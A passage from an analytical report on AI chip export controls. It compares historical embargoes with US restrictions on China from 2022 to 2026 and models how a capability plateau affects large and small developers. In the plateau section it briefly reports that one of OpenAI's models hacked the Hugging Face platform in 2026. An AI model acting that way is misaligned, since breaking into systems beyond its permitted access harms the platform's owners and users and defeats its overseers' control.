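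India was the only other large supplier, and by 1862 it provided 74% of British imports. Its cotton was dirtier and had shorter fibres, and existing machines struggled to remove the seeds without damaging it. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2014) identified three types of machine that dealt with these problems and compared their patents with those for 19 other types of spinning technology. During the war, patents for the three roughly tripled relative to the others. Their share of patents across all 22 types rose from 4–6% before the war to a peak of over 15% in 1863, and was back to 6% by 1867.

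Mills could soon buy new machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer, apparently made no cotton gins (machines that remove seeds) before the war, then made four successive designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–1868. The estimate is rough because it assumes that Indian cotton caused the whole rise in waste at the start of the war.

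Many people in the trade thought the South could not produce as much cotton without slavery, so inventors could expect the market for the new machines to outlast the war, which probably encouraged invention. Inventors have much less reason to invest when everyone expects an embargo to end within months.

Even with the new machines, Britain's shift away from American cotton was temporary, and India's share of British cotton imports had returned to its pre-war level by the late 1870s. Hanlon suggests that the machines may have mainly benefited mills in Japan, China, continental Europe and India, which bought them from Britain and relied more on Indian cotton. Methods that a chip shortage forces one country to invent may likewise end up helping developers elsewhere.

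DeepSeek's scheduling method for chips with slow connections resembles the machines for Indian cotton, since both make an inferior input more useful. But Britain already had the world's leading textile machine industry, while the target of a chip embargo is usually behind in the technology it needs. American cotton also stayed much the same from year to year, but a developer that learns to use weaker chips has to compete with rivals whose chips keep improving.

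### American synthetic rubber

Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off 97% of America's natural rubber supply. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) reports that the stockpile peaked that April at 634,152 long tons, about ten months' use at the 1941 rate. Other natural sources could not fill the gap. Officials had predicted 120,000 tons from Latin America for 1944 but received 32,800. Guayule, a desert shrub that produces rubber, takes four years to mature.

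Chemists already knew how to make a general-purpose synthetic rubber, which Germany called Buna-S. Its American version was GR-S, and the Polymer Science Learning Center gives its yearly output:

| Year | GR-S output (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 |
| 1943 | 182,259 |
| 1944 | 670,268 |
| 1945 | 756,042 |

Field argues that historians have been too generous to the US synthetic rubber programme. In November 1940 government advisers proposed plants to make 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, rejected the plan and cancelled the whole programme the following February. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, nobody had started building a plant for butadiene, the hardest ingredient to make in bulk. Manufacturers also had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost all products. By the end of 1944 the natural stockpile was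 down to 93,650 tons, so synthetic rubber arrived barely in time.

The shortage also changed who owned rubber production. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes the government taking control of around 51 plants in 1943, while companies and universities shared patents. Natural rubber became available again after the war, but the government still supported the new industry. The Rubber Act of 1948 required the country to maintain production capacity and to make and use minimum amounts of synthetic rubber, according to a message from President Truman published by The American Presidency Project (1950).

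Early in Eisenhower's presidency, nearly two-thirds of the rubber used in the United States still came from government-owned plants, according to Time. The government then sold the 27 plants, which Time reported had cost $500 million and had a book value of $160 million. The six biggest sold first, and the buyers included Goodrich-Gulf Chemicals and Texas-U.S. Chemical. The embargo period created a new centre of production, but its ownership passed from the state to a fairly small group of companies.

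Rubber is a poor guide to how quickly a country could replace AI chips. The United States had a large chemical industry and a known process, and it needed much the same rubber in 1945 as in 1941. The rubber shortage was also more urgent than a chip shortage would be, because factories use up rubber, while a data centre can keep using its old chips.

### Computers that became ordinary

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced the System/360's successor. Copying gave the Soviet bloc a proven design but tied its computer industry to an older generation of machines.

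After the United States limited which Cray supercomputer India could buy, India set up its own development centre, C-DAC, in 1988. Three years later C-DAC introduced the PARAM 8000, which linked many commercially available processors made by the British company Inmos. India gained a useful supercomputer and the skills to build more, but it still relied on foreign companies for processors.

Ordinary processors also undermined the American controls of the 1990s. The government defined a high-performance computer by its theoretical operations per second, and exporters needed a licence for machines above a threshold. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the threshold rose from 7 billion operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion by 2002, equivalent to doubling about every 15 months. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as one that the US government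 classified as a weapon.

The government raised the thresholds because it could not realistically control computers that shops sold to the public, and because users could link many of them together. At any given time the controls could still delay access to the most powerful machines, but they could not keep a fixed level of performance scarce for long.

Of the four cases, this case is the most similar to AI chips in technology, but not in supply. By the 1990s many supercomputers used processors similar to those in office computers, while the leading AI chips depend on a handful of suppliers. Linking thousands of weaker chips for training also takes fast connections and skilled engineers. Governments can therefore monitor the supply of AI chips more easily, though any fixed performance threshold will still become outdated.

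### What decides the outcome

| Case | Available substitute | Pace of the technology | Who had to enforce the cut-off | Home market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton | Costlier French yarn | Fast | Ports across Europe | The French Empire |
| British cotton | Indian cotton | Slow | The Union Navy | Britain's export-heavy textile industry |
| American rubber | Synthetic rubber | Slow | Japan | A large car and arms industry |
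| Computers | Copies and linked processors | Fast | The US and its allies | Large in the Soviet bloc, small in India |

A substitute can be useful even if it is worse than the original. Indian cotton and synthetic rubber were both worse for some uses, but people could start improving them immediately. For a country under a chip embargo, the substitutes are domestic AI chips and more efficient training methods. They help most if developers can use them together, since a good chip with poor software may sit idle much of the time.

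Fast progress makes it harder to create a second centre. If the best technology improves *g*-fold a year and a country needs *n* years to copy today's version, the copy will be *g*ⁿ times behind the best technology when it is ready. With rubber, *g* was close to 1, so a late programme could still succeed. At the rate the computer thresholds rose, about 1.7-fold a year, a five-year project would finish roughly fifteenfold behind. But older technology also gets cheap quickly, so an embargo can preserve a lead at the frontier while failing to keep older capabilities out of reach.

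A cut-off tends to last longer when fewer suppliers must agree to it. If each has a 90% chance of holding firm, independently of the others, three suppliers have a 73% chance of all holding firm, but 17 suppliers have only a 17% chance. In reality, one supplier's defection makes others more likely to follow, because those still holding firm lose sales without denying the target anything. Napoleon had this problem with Europe's ports. AI chips have few essential suppliers, which makes an embargo easier to maintain as long as their governments cooperate.

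The size of the home market determines whether domestic producers can recover their fixed costs. If designing a chip and preparing a factory costs $10 billion, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip when the producer sells a million, and $1,000 when it sells ten million. China's large internet companies offer its chip makers a far bigger market than Indian research institutes could offer C-DAC.

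A government can also reserve that market for domestic producers after foreign supplies return, as France did with tariffs and the United States did with rules on rubber use. A country that fears another cut-off has good reason to protect its chipmakers in the same way, so foreign suppliers may not win back all their customers when an embargo ends.

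## The chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has revised its chip controls on China about once a year since introducing them in October 2022. Most revisions closed a route that Chinese companies had found around the previous version, but the January 2026 revision opened a new route. Chinese companies still get almost half their AI computing by renting chips in other countries or smuggling them in. Judging what the controls have achieved requires estimating how much computing reaches China by each route.

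### Closing one route after another

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and advanced chipmaking equipment. The rule identified restricted chips by their performance, so Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the thresholds, such as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

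A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*, this version covered more chips, added countries in the Middle East, and applied to companies based in China wherever they operated. Alibaba could no longer buy advanced chips for its data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean company could still buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba.

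In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security targeted the parts and machines that China needs to make its own chips. Its rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), relies on a legal doctrine that extends American law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory. This affected Huawei directly, because its leading chip of 2025 used memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

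The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on closed model weights, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, also required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration gave up enforcing it days before that deadline, but took 18 months to issue a replacement. In the meantime, data-centre companies in countries such as Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent them.

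### Approving the H200

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, with a 25% fee for the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets out the terms. Until then BIS had normally refused licences for such chips under a "presumption of denial". It now decides case by case for chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a *total processing performance* (TPP) below 21,000.

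TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The H200 has the same arithmetic power but more memory. A chip just under the limit would have about 1.3 times the arithmetic power of either.

The exporter must also certify that the exports will not delay chip deliveries to American customers, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The easier policy applies only to chips installed in China, so a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Europe still faces a presumption of denial.

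On 19 November 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to release the licensing figures (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 through May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had applied to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD.

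Only a small fraction of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

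### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule that finally replaced the AI Diffusion Rule deals mainly with rented chips. BIS released it on 16 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both say it took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. Some early reports, including ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), wrongly described it as taking effect immediately.

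An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s.

That is enough for some training, but not at the frontier. With 750 chips, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in about five months. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 40% of their peak speed the same chips would need

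2 × 10²⁵ / (750 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or just over a year. The limit applies jointly to data centres that share their work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster into connected sites. Chinese companies could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres. That would work for answering users' questions but hardly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The rule will therefore probably restrict training more than inference.

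BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts users see. This exemption will be difficult to police. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* points out that Alibaba and ByteDance rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and develop advanced models alongside their commercial businesses.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it starts using such chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

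To reduce smuggling, BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It already did so for about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that US-headquartered companies are exempt in the five new countries but must report monthly. The United Arab Emirates now has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight. The rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced controls on model weights.

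BIS also claimed that some earlier rentals had been illegal. In its view, exporters had always needed a licence for the chips if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advised violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable, and Reuters reports that companies in Singapore could buy the chips without a licence until November. If BIS is right, part of Southeast Asia's data-centre industry broke American law, though most of the industry thought it was using a loophole.

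### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes about 3.8% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share is only 6%.

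David Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, cites a lower figure of 1–2% from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It is lower partly because it compares Huawei with all American production, including chips from Nvidia's competitors.

Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Epoch AI estimated which chips Huawei could make from each source of memory:

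| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About one chip in six has Chinese HBM. A third of the chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. The 950PR does not use HBM. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, because that stage needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

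China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is expanding its HBM production, so this shortage should ease. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from almost threefold to ninefold. In 2028 the two together make

11 × 9 = 99

so with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China supplied to it that year, it would reach about 11%.

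Nvidia's chips do more arithmetic than Huawei's partly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Huawei compensates by putting more silicon into each package and linking up to 384 chips into one system, but larger packages are harder to make without defects.

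Huawei does better on price. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chips could therefore be good value for some kinds of inference, though Huawei can't make enough of them to take advantage of this.

The 879,000 approved American chips would have supplied about as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 output. A few months of licensing decisions in Washington could therefore affect Chinese developers' supply of compute as much as a year of Huawei's production.

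### How much China rents and smuggles

The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets 24% of its AI computing in 2026 from chips rented abroad and 22% from smuggled chips. Before the November rule, it projected that the rented share could reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The volume of smuggling is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lower end is fairly well documented, because indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000, but the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

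Epoch AI found evidence of smuggling through Malaysia in a gap between trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $40,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy at most 80,000 chips. Customs records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and even if smuggling explains the whole gap, most smuggled chips must have taken other routes.

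China's share of the world's AI compute is 5% in Epoch's ownership data, and adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises it to about 9%. ChinaTalk also counts rented computing and arrives at about an eighth. The two estimates are consistent, since adding a quarter for rentals to the 9% gives roughly 12%, but they aren't fully independent because both use Epoch's world total.

For frontier training, the type of chip may matter more than the share. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. His claim is unconfirmed, and Singh's report doesn't say whether the chips were in China or abroad. If he is right, the developers closest to the frontier depend more on rented and smuggled chips than the average Chinese company does.

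### What the November rule could cost Chinese developers

The lag formula gives a rough idea of how much the rule could slow Chinese developers. If they lost all their rented chips and nothing else changed, they would have 76% as much compute as before. Their lag would grow by

ln(1/0.76) / ln *g*

where *g* is the yearly improvement in compute efficiency. That is about 2.3 months at *g* = 4.2, or 1.2 months if algorithms improve tenfold a year (*g* = 14). If they lost their smuggled chips as well, the total would be about five months or three. Since open-weight models trail by roughly six months, these are noticeable delays, but closing both routes would not put China years behind.

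The delay would be longer if, as DePue's claim implies, developers mainly use the foreign chips to train their best models, and shorter if they could move domestic chips from other work to training. The formula also assumes a one-time loss, but a company that can't rent abroad also misses the chips it would have added next year. If rented chips really were on course to provide a third of China's computing, the loss of those future chips could come to matter more than the initial loss.

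The controls' effect also depends heavily on enforcement, which has been thin. The Commerce Department had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, according to Mint, and only one covered Southeast Asia. In December 2025 an officer visited a warehouse in the region to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the staff showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which the company had sent to China. The department plans to have 20 officers by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

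Stricter rules on renting could also increase smuggling. People in the industry told Mint that some smaller data-centre companies with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to send their chips to China. Washington would then be unable to cut off chips that it could have cut off in Malaysia.

### The case for tighter controls

Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the approvals "astonishing" because more than 30% of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. He also questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. Supporters of tighter controls think that the United States can keep its lead by denying China chips, and that selling H200s reduces that lead.

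This assumes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute. Feith argues that it increasingly does, because developers need chips to train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which supports him. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, which is evidence against his argument, but it came five months later, so compute seems to matter most for reaching a given level of performance first.

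For the controls to work, China must also be unable to replace the chips it loses. The evidence that it cannot is strong for the period up to about 2030. Huawei would need to increase its production 26-fold just to match Nvidia's 2026 output, and it lacks the memory chips and chipmaking machines to do so.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case, because almost half of China's computing comes from chips that it rents abroad or smuggles in. But enforcement has hardly had a fair test, with only eight officers for the whole world. Rentals should be easier to stop than smuggling, because the data centres that serve large Chinese companies are big and their owners have a lot to lose if America blacklists them. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" of the November rule would make a substantial difference.

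Finally, a delay of several months has to be worth its drawbacks. That depends on what China would do with the chips, which can't be determined from the Pentagon list. Alibaba and Tencent serve hundreds of millions of consumers and could use every approved chip for shopping and chat. But nobody in Washington can check whether they also do military work, and a model trained for customers may later be useful to an army.

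### The case for selling chips

Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that the United States would benefit if the company could sell more chips in China. The usual argument is that an embargo creates a competitor, makes Chinese developers less dependent on American technology and gives up a large market.

Huawei's near-doubling of output this year fits the first of these claims. DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027, which would give Huawei a demanding customer at the frontier. But Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of memory, not of buyers, so selling H200s to China would probably reduce Huawei's prices and profits without reducing the number of chips it makes this year. The longer-term effect could be larger, because CXMT and SMIC will invest more if they expect Nvidia to stay out of the market.

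Huang's side has a better argument about software. Most developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, and moving to Huawei's less mature system takes time and money. According to Singh, most large Chinese technology companies still rely heavily on CUDA to train their models. After four years of controls, that dependence has proved more durable than critics of the controls feared, but access to rented Nvidia chips probably helped preserve it. If the November rule works, these companies will have a much stronger reason to switch.

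The controls cost exporters revenue, but the loss is easy to overstate. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, the 3.4 million chips for which exporters sought licences would be worth $85 billion, but exporters may have applied for more than they could sell. As long as memory and advanced foundry capacity are scarce, Nvidia can also sell most of the chips it doesn't send to China to other buyers. Losing the Chinese market would matter more if demand elsewhere slowed.

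Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this. He also said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. That claim has looked much weaker since March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. In November he resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, and returned 11 days later. This is a good reason to doubt him on smuggling, but it doesn't refute the economic argument.

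The two sides differ partly over how long the contest will last. If the next three or four years decide it, the case for tight controls is stronger, because Huawei can't replace the missing chips in time. If it lasts for decades, a protected, well-funded Chinese industry could harm the United States more than a temporary lead would help it. The evidence on Huawei's output supports the controls for this decade, but is a much weaker guide to the next one.

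### China without controls

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls. Its share of the world's chips might have fallen anyway, because American hyperscalers have increased their spending so quickly. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan lists capital as well as compute among the constraints on China's AI industry. He also attributes Chinese companies' focus on efficient models and wide adoption partly to Beijing's own priorities.

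There is good evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips. Exporters sought to ship them 3.4 million chips in six months, more than the roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents China had access to at the end of 2025, including rented and smuggled chips. Companies wouldn't pay smugglers or build their business around data centres in Malaysia if they could get enough chips at home.

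But Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying American chips, to build up its own suppliers. Slow H200 deliveries could therefore be due to American conditions, Chinese pressure on buyers, or both, and the licence records don't show which. If Beijing would have blocked most of the purchases anyway, the approvals gave China less than McGuire fears. Nvidia has also lost less to Washington's controls than the size of the Chinese market suggests, and lifting them would not bring back all of its former customers.

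### Who gained what

Huawei, SMIC and CXMT gained customers with few alternatives. Washington can't cut off the chips they make, so China now has a small supply of its own, which still depends partly on foreign memory. This second centre of production has not yet spread control over chips much more widely.

Data-centre companies in Malaysia and neighbouring countries gained from the gap in the rules. Investors put more than $30 billion into the region's industry, much of it to serve Chinese customers. These companies still own their chips but can no longer choose their customers freely. A day after the November rule took effect, a subsidiary of the Dubai-based operator Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal in Malaysia. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

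American companies are the most likely new tenants, and operators may have to cut prices to attract them. If rented chips made up 24% of China's 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about 600,000 could go to new tenants, roughly as many as SpaceXAI was using in December 2025. The hyperscalers also benefit from the exemption in the five new countries, where they can keep installing chips without the licences that local competitors need. The controls therefore reduce China's share and concentrate ownership further among American companies.

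The US government gained the most in legal power, since it can now influence who uses a Malaysian company's chips in Malaysia. How it uses that power depends on politics within the administration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China.

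Congress may extend this power further through the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. Nvidia opposes the requirement, though it has built software that could show which country a chip is operating in and offers it to customers as an option. If the act passes, US officials could find out that a server had left Malaysia without sending anyone to inspect it.

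## What a technical plateau would do to the gap between large and small developers

A *plateau* is a period in which more compute or better methods bring little further useful capability. Chip controls protect a lead only while extra chips still produce better models. During a plateau, the leader could keep adding chips and gain little from them, while a rival with far less compute caught up. People use the word "plateau" for at least four different situations, and only some of them help small developers.

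### Four things people call a plateau

A *technical ceiling* is a limit on performance itself. For example, a model that predicts the next word of a text will always make some errors, because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable.

Such a ceiling blocks the performance effect but not the access effect. In the earlier example, the invented budgets are $100 million, $10 million and $100,000, and training costs fall 4.2-fold a year. If the largest developer's $100 million model is as good as a model can be, the second developer can afford an equally good one 1.6 years later, and the third 4.8 years later. The leader would otherwise have a much better model by then, but the ceiling rules out any improvement, so all three end up level.

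The access effect requires training costs to keep falling. If researchers ran out of more efficient methods, it would slow, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait almost seven years for cheaper chips to close the gap.

A task reaches a *practical ceiling* when better models exist but no longer make a difference to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most household uses, and recommends Fable for difficult or very long tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly reports that its everyday model, Sol, comes within half a point of its best model, Astra, on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. But the same two companies own the cheaper models, and a practical ceiling spreads control only once other developers' models are also good enough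 for the task.

Models have not reached that point in professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

In a *halt in spending growth*, the leaders stop raising their budgets, but models keep improving because chips and algorithms do. If followers also hold their budgets flat, the ratio between large and small budgets stays the same, and so does the lag. Followers catch up only if they keep raising their budgets.

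Finally, leading developers can choose to slow down, or governments can make them. In August 2026, OpenAI decided to slow its frontier development after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might therefore be the company's last major release for a while. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

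Each month that the leaders make no progress can shorten the lag of a developer that keeps improving by up to a month. The reduction would probably be smaller, because followers who distil the leaders' models would have no better answers to copy. If the leaders paused only their releases, the lag measured from released models would shrink, but the true lag would not. The slowdown of 2026 was mild. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and outside researchers found that Anthropic's models had been improving faster than before.

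### How the gap opens and closes

A technical ceiling can make developers converge long before anyone reaches it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a frontier developer with a "meek" one. Both start with a budget of $1,000. The meek developer spends that amount on each new model, while the frontier developer multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year.

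They measure performance by *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Loss falls with training compute *C* as

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *L*₀

where *A* = 1,070 and α = 0.155. The last term, *L*₀ = 1.7, is the technical ceiling, or here a floor, because no amount of compute brings the loss below it. *C* is *effective* compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional operations. It depends on four values:

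| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *C*₀ | Operations that $1,000 buys at the start | 10²⁰ |
| *g*ₕ | Yearly gain from cheaper chips | 1.4-fold |
| *g*ₐ | Yearly gain from better algorithms | 2.8-fold |
| *g*ᵢ | Yearly growth of the frontier budget | 3.57-fold |

Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The frontier developer's grows 14-fold. Subtracting one loss from the other removes *L*₀ and leaves

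gap = *A* × *C*₀^(−α) × [(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)^(−α*t*) − (*g*ₐ*g*ₕ*g*ᵢ)^(−α*t*)]

The first term in the square brackets represents the meek developer's distance from the floor after *t* years, and the second the frontier developer's. They start out equal. The frontier developer's distance shrinks faster, which opens a gap. Once it is close to zero, the frontier developer has little left to gain, while the meek one keeps approaching the floor. The gap is widest when its derivative is zero, at

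*t* = ln[ln(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ*g*ᵢ) / ln(*g*ₐ*g*ₕ)] / (α ln *g*ᵢ)

With these values, that is after about 3.3 years.

| Year | Frontier budget | Meek developer's distance from the floor | Frontier developer's distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

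When the gap is widest, the small developer's model typically gives the correct next token a probability 18% lower than the frontier developer's model does. After ten years the difference is only about 8%, although the frontier developer by then spends 340,000 times as much.

The timing depends mostly on α. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, which has an exponent of 0.057, the peak comes later, after roughly ten years. The starting budget changes the calendar date of the peak but not the waiting time, because year 0 is when that budget was enough for a frontier model. For a budget of $1,000, year 0 was 2017, so the peak would have come around 2020.

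If the frontier budget stopped growing after year 5, the gap in year 10 would be only a little smaller, at about 0.06 instead of 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues explain that by then the frontier developer gains very little from additional compute.

### A small gap in loss can be a large gap in ability

Under the same assumptions, the meek developer's position looks much worse when measured by its lag in years. It needs 3.1 years to match the model that the frontier developer builds at year 3.3, when the gap in loss peaks. It needs 9.3 years to match the model from year 10, although the gap in loss has fallen by more than half by then.

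GPT-3 shows what such a gap can mean in practice. It cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. If that cost fell 3.92-fold a year, as the paper assumes, a model with the same loss would cost about $1,270 to train in 2026, slightly more than the meek developer's budget. The formula puts the meek developer only about 0.1 behind the frontier that year. But very few people would pay as much for a model like GPT-3, even one with modern training in following instructions, as they would for GPT-6.2 Astra.

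Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Most text contains no sums, so learning arithmetic hardly changes a model's average loss. To get closer to real abilities, they also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap in scores again opens and then closes, but it lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row.

People who only want to run a model can catch up sooner. The paper assumes that a user with a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens can run a model nine times as large each year. Larger models also need more training data, so a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train. The effective training compute behind the user's model therefore grows 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold, a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. At Tadepalli's slower estimate of the fall in running costs, which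 includes cheaper chips, it would still grow about 34-fold. Eventually the user can afford to run the best model, provided its owner publishes the weights or sells access.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at actual models. The best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came very close to the overall leader on MMLU-Pro. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, the gap stayed constant or widened, though they consider those data inconclusive.

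### Two software engineers

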